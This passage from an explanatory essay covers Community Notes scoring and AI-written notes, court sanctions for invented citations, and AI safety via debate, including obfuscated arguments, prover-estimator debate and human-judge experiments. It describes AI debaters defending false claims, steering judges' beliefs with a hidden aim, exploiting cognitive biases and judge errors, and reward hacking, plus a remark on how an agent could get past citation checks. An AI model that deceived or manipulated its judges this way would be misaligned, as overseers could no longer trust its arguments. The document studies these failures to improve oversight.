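Note A has the higher average, but the raters' politics explain all of its support, so it scores 0. The software also applies a fixed penalty that pulls every score toward zero, especially when there are few ratings. If the penalty weighs as much as ten ratings, note B would score 0.25 × 100/110 = 0.23 with 100 ratings and 0.25 × 10/20 = 0.125 with ten.

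Because the rule measures agreement between the two sides, it can pass a false note that both believe and will reject a true one that only one side accepts. Organized voting may also change a note's status. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that gained "helpful" status in about three hours and lost it a day later, after the channel it corrected had asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down.

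### How AI-written notes fare

AI writers have to pass an entry test based on their last 50 notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who run the system, require that at least 95% of the notes have links that open. After that, an AI writer's daily allowance depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes counted

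If raters approve 20 of 100 notes, reject 5 and reach no verdict on 75, the hit rate is 15%. A writer with a 10% hit rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% hit rate may submit 500.

In June 2026 a single AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes on X and 52% of those shown to users. SpaceXAI, which employs Miller and colleagues, owns the system.

Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on the comparison. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and finds that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, partly because it released posts to AI writers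 only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 compared with 0.18).

Raters can also say what they liked or disliked about a note. They credited Li and Bakker's AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% compared with 51%). But among ratings that were less than fully favorable, they marked the AI notes as incorrect about as often as the human ones (24% and 23%). The most common complaint about AI notes compared with human ones was that they were unnecessary, often because the model had taken a joke literally.

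None of these studies checked whether the notes were accurate. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that work appeared before X allowed AI writers. This matters because one of the Community Writer's models was trained further on what people had found helpful. Such training rewards the model for winning approval, which is the first premise of the argument that training favors persuasive errors. Errors are probably less likely to get past raters because a note needs approval from two opposed groups, but both groups may read the short note without opening its source.

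Most notes never get a verdict. R Street Institute reports that among notes with a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were shown. Dividing the overall shown rates by these figures implies that about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes got a verdict.

### Who finds the fault and who pays

| | Courts | ACL 2026 | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the fault | Other lawyers or the judge | Software, then organizers | Volunteer raters |
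| Who has to show what | The lawyer must explain the error; a judge acting alone must find bad faith | Organizers must confirm that the work does not exist | The note must win agreement before X shows it |
| What counts against the writer | Citing authorities without checking them | Citing a work that does not exist | A note that raters find unhelpful |
| Who pays | The lawyer, and sometimes the client | The authors | The AI writer's operator, through a smaller allowance |

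Courts, conferences and platforms apply their firmest rules to citations of sources that don't exist, because one search or a program can check whether a source is real. To find out whether a source has been misdescribed, someone has to take the time to read it. A developer who wanted an agent to get past these checks would therefore do best to make sure every source is real, but that wouldn't fix the many citations to real sources that don't support the claims attached to them.

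Stated confidence plays no part in any of these rulings. Failla wrote that if Feldman "could not verify a citation, he should not have cited it", which would rule out a citation marked "80% sure". An AI writer on X gives only a yes or no answer on whether its source is trustworthy, according to X's documentation. A court's findings could still be used to score stated confidence. If an agent had given 95% confidence that each of the 60 cases in Feldman's brief existed, its Brier score would be (46 × 0.0025 + 14 × 0.9025)/60 = 0.21. Always stating the base rate of 77% would have scored better, at 0.18.

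The penalty usually falls on whoever used the system. Feldman and Lindsay had to pay, rather than the companies whose software they used. In a third New York case, Judge Dale Ho awarded $85,056 in fees over motions with invented citations and leftover prompts. The National Law Review (2026) concludes that lawyers can't escape the duty to verify by attributing the work to someone else. The Community Writer is different because SpaceXAI, which makes its models, also runs it. When raters reject its notes, SpaceXAI loses part of its allowance.

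## Debate between AI systems as a test of long arguments

Courts, conferences and Community Notes rule on one citation or one short note at a time. The twenty-step argument for replacing the county's bridge is harder to rule on, because the council can check any single step but may not have time to check them all. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a procedure called debate for such cases. One AI system defends an answer, a second attacks it, and a human judge decides who won. Developers would train both systems using the judge's decisions as the reward.

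The judge can decide a debate without following the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large code change. The reviewing system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The coding system defends the function by tracing it line by line, and the reviewer objects to a single line, which calls a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

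Each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, so a very long argument can be checked in a few rounds. Suppose an argument has about a million steps (2²⁰) and the attacker can always tell which half contains an error. After 20 rounds, the judge has only one step left to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with little computing power can use such debates to decide questions far too complex for it to work out alone.

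Debate of this kind works only if an honest attacker can find the flaw. The original proof assumes this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. If the attacker has to guess which half to pursue, the chance of reaching the single bad step after 20 rounds is about one in a million, so the judge will almost always find the last step correct.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a debater attacking a flawed argument often can't find the flaw. In their debates about physics, people played the debaters and the judge. For every question they had been studying, it seemed possible to defend the wrong answer with an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know contains a flaw that neither can feasibly locate.

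Their simplest example is the 617-digit number RSA-2048. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the subclaims that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one subclaim is false, but if an opponent could always tell which one, it could factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, and the judge will almost certainly find no factor in whichever small range the opponent finally picks.

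A judge might see through this example because searching for factors is obviously much harder than testing whether a number is prime. Barnes and Christiano found no such clue in the physics arguments.

The judge also can't reject every argument an opponent calls suspicious, because a dishonest opponent can claim that a sound argument has a mistake somewhere. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also right. Two honest physics arguments had about 30 parts each with less than half of each written out. The largest disagreement over a final part was between about 100% and 96%, so the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a part to favor the honest debater.

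Barnes and Christiano scored the debaters' stated probabilities with a logarithmic rule, which discourages overconfidence but doesn't help anyone locate a flaw. Suppose a subclaim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater states 98% while the dishonest one states 99.99%. If the higher number wins whenever the subclaim is true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 more than the honest one when the subclaim is true and 5.3 less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 less.

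Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust a long argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument would have to be fairly short, or robust enough to be wrong only if many of its parts are wrong.

### The prover and the estimator

One earlier way around the problem, a protocol from 2024, makes debaters write out the complete argument, which gives up most of the savings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed the attacker's job. The attacker, now called the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw, only to give suitable probabilities. The defender, called the prover, has to show that those probabilities are wrong. A debate runs like this:

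1. The prover states whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The prover's initial reward is larger, on average, the more probability the estimator gives to its answer.
2. The prover commits to whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A program draws true-or-false answers at random from those probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains.
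4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. In the last round, a human judges the one small claim that is left, and the verdict takes the place of the random draw.

After step 1, the prover and estimator are betting on stated confidence. If the estimator gave the final claim a probability q and the human verdict is y (1 for true, 0 for false), the prover receives

s × (y − q)

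where s is 1 if it called q too low, −1 if it called q too high and 0 if it called q about right. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. Suppose q is 70% and the prover calls it too low. The prover gains 0.30 if the claim is true and loses 0.70 if it is false. If the real chance is p, the average gain is 0.30p − 0.70(1 − p) = p − 0.70. The prover therefore profits only if it knows which way the estimator's number is wrong.

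An obfuscated argument gives the prover no such knowledge. Suppose it defends a false claim with 20 subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives the claim 0% and each subclaim 95%, adding that exactly one of them is false. These numbers agree with one another, so the prover gains nothing from pointing out an inconsistency. If it picks a subclaim and calls 95% too low, it gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other:

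(19 × 0.05 − 0.95) / 20 = 0

The prover also earns 0 on average if it says 95% is too high. In the original form of debate, an attacker who picked a subclaim at random would have lost 19 times out of 20. Here the prover has to prove the estimator wrong and can't, so it gains nothing from the false claim.

The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims as well as for each subclaim, because separate probabilities can't express that exactly one subclaim is false.

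### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. Completeness means that an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least R, whatever the estimator does, if it gives the right answer, knows whether each subclaim is true and splits the claim in a stable way. Soundness means that a prover can't gain by being dishonest. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to R times the share of its answers that are right, plus a small error. A prover that answers 70% of the questions correctly therefore gets at most about 0.7R.

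Debate is sound on average over many questions, but the reward from any one debate depends partly on luck. The method is therefore better suited to training an agent than to settling a single dispute, such as one about a bridge.

According to the paper, the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. That depends on splitting each claim into only a few subclaims, because the proof's limit on the estimator's size contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 10¹⁸ for 20. A 20-part argument would have to be split in stages, unless the estimator can be far smaller than this limit.

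The soundness proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find one another way.

Completeness is also demanding because it requires the prover to know the answer to every subclaim. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably confident of an answer but can't write down an argument that a layperson could check. An agent with this kind of knowledge might be unable to defend a correct answer.

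### Needing all twenty subclaims, or only twelve

A split is stable if small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. The smaller ρ (rho) is, the more stable the split.

Suppose an agent offers the council one of two arguments for replacing the bridge. One is a chain of 20 steps, all of which must be right. The other rests on 20 inspections that each found serious damage, and the council has agreed to replace the bridge if at least 12 of those findings are right. The table shows the chance that each argument holds. In the worst case, the errors are spread so that they overturn the conclusion as often as possible.

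| Chance that each subclaim is right | All 20 needed, independent errors | All 20 needed, worst case | 12 needed, independent errors | 12 needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 80% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 0% | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 90% | 12% | 0% | over 99.9% | 78% |

If the chance for each subclaim falls from 99% to 95%, the chain goes from probably sound to probably unsound, while the argument from inspections barely changes. One error breaks the chain, but nine inspections have to be wrong at once to overturn the other conclusion. In general, if m subclaims are true and the conclusion needs t of them,

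ρ = m / (m − t + 1)

This gives 20 for the chain and 20/9, or about 2.2, for the inspections. A threshold doesn't protect an argument that barely meets it. If only 12 of the 20 inspections had found damage, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and ρ would be 12.

The protocol needs stability because a dishonest estimator can otherwise hide a large error by spreading it across many steps. Even if all 20 steps of the chain are true, the estimator can give the conclusion 0% and each step 95%, the same numbers it gave for the obfuscated argument. The honest prover then gains only 0.05 by calling one of the estimates too low. With the inspections, an estimator that gives the conclusion 0% has to make at least nine findings wrong every time. The average probability it gives a finding is then at most 55%, so the prover can gain at least 0.45.

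The protocol makes up for small gains by multiplying the payments by ρ in each round, so an estimator caught late loses more than it gained earlier. But training on unstable arguments is still slow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. For three rounds, ρᵈ is 8,000 for splits like the chain and 11 for splits like the inspections.

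The soundness theorem holds even if an argument is unstable, but a correct argument that is unstable may lose the debate. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. They defend the restriction to stable arguments by saying that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on an exact combination of many imprecise judgments.

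An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). This definition was incorrect and led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version instead limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability and allows the errors to be related in any way, as in the worst-case columns of the table.

### Choosing subclaims at random

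*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. The defender splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true, without giving probabilities. The attacker can win at once by showing that the split is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion. The process repeats until a human judges the last subclaim.

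The attacker can pick a subclaim at random without knowing where the flaw is. If the defender claims that all 20 inspections found damage but fewer than 12 did, at least nine of its subclaims are false, so a random pick has at least a 45% chance of finding one. For the chain, the chance may be only 5%. If each subclaim splits in the same way for three rounds, the chance of exposing a lie in one debate is 0.45³, or 9%, for the inspections and 0.05³, or one in 8,000, for the chain. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 32 debates for the inspections and about 24,000 for the chain. A council that set its limit for ρ below 20 would reject the chain immediately.

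The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question, not just on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever its opponent does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any checker needs a number of human judgments roughly proportional to ρᵈ to detect a flaw reliably. This holds for each individual argument, so they call their protocol instance-optimal. The proof assumes, as earlier theories of debate did, that the checker can learn about human judgment only by asking for it. Under that assumption, the problem of obfuscated arguments remains for conclusions that need all their parts. A debate can reject such an argument for being fragile, but it can't determine with few human judgments whether the argument is sound.

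### Correct verdicts with a hidden aim

These theorems concern whether the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with a correct answer and still use the debate to influence the judge's other beliefs. In its example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. The debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it chooses evidence that suggests this. The judge reaches the right verdict on safety but also forms a belief about maintenance that nobody examined.

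Their theorem is about the 2024 protocol, in which the defender reports a probability at every step and the opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. A slight bias in each report is too small to challenge successfully and hardly affects who wins. But the information these biases convey about the other question adds up, and it can become substantial in a debate with enough steps.

Holland and colleagues propose a second kind of challenge, based on the average error over many recent steps. Averaging over 100 steps lets the opponent detect a consistent bias a tenth as large as one it could detect in a single step, but gives the judge more to check. The challenge limits the bias but doesn't remove it. Their result is a proof about an idealized debate, not a measurement of language models' behavior, and they did not analyze prover-estimator debate.

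### Experiments with real judges

Experiments have mostly used a much simpler kind of debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and chooses between two answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main results from 2024. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no such advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

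Both experiments also compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That condition favors debate, because in a debate one debater always defends the right answer. By contrast, a user whose agent is right 90% of the time could reach 90% accuracy just by believing it.

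Two studies from 2025 were fairly encouraging. Rahman and colleagues reported that debate helped in assessing controversial claims. Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), their results showed that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the stronger model improved.

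Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent trial, with 507 human participants. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

| Judge and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
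|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, but they started below the 50% they would have got by guessing. Afterwards, 57.6% chose correctly, which fits 53 people out of a sample of 92. With so few people, that score is not reliably better than guessing. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain could easily be chance. After the debate, judges who were highly confident were right more often, so their confidence contained some information.

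Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have got worse. Both were already right about 85% of the time, so they had less room to improve than the human judges did.

How a debater argues can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate between models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a known bias in human judgment. This moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), although the evidence in the story was the same.

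The experiment shows that such manipulation can work, but not how common it is. Liu and colleagues told the models to use these styles and kept only debates in which the style had changed the verdict of at least one model judge. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself. People were right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% compared with 41%), but the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so differences between the stories could explain that result.

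Judges who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. This correlation doesn't prove that telling judges to look at physical evidence would help, but that would be easy to test.

### Training with debate

The debaters in these two trials had no special training in debate, but several studies have used debate to train models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate lets a weaker judge give better rewards for a stronger model's answers. Its comparison is fairer to consultancy, since the consultant doesn't have to defend an assigned answer. Carro and colleagues describe two other results from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as judge and improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues found that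 debate training reduced reward hacking, which is earning the reward without doing the task, compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback.

Nobody appears to have tested prover-estimator debate with trained models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments to future work. They recommend giving the two models different roles and updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a well-prepared opponent. They also suggest taking the estimator's probabilities from repeated samples or from token probabilities. A test would have to show that a model can learn to give probabilities good enough to keep a prover from gaining by dishonesty. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues examined fell far short of that, since their estimates barely separated working patches from broken ones.
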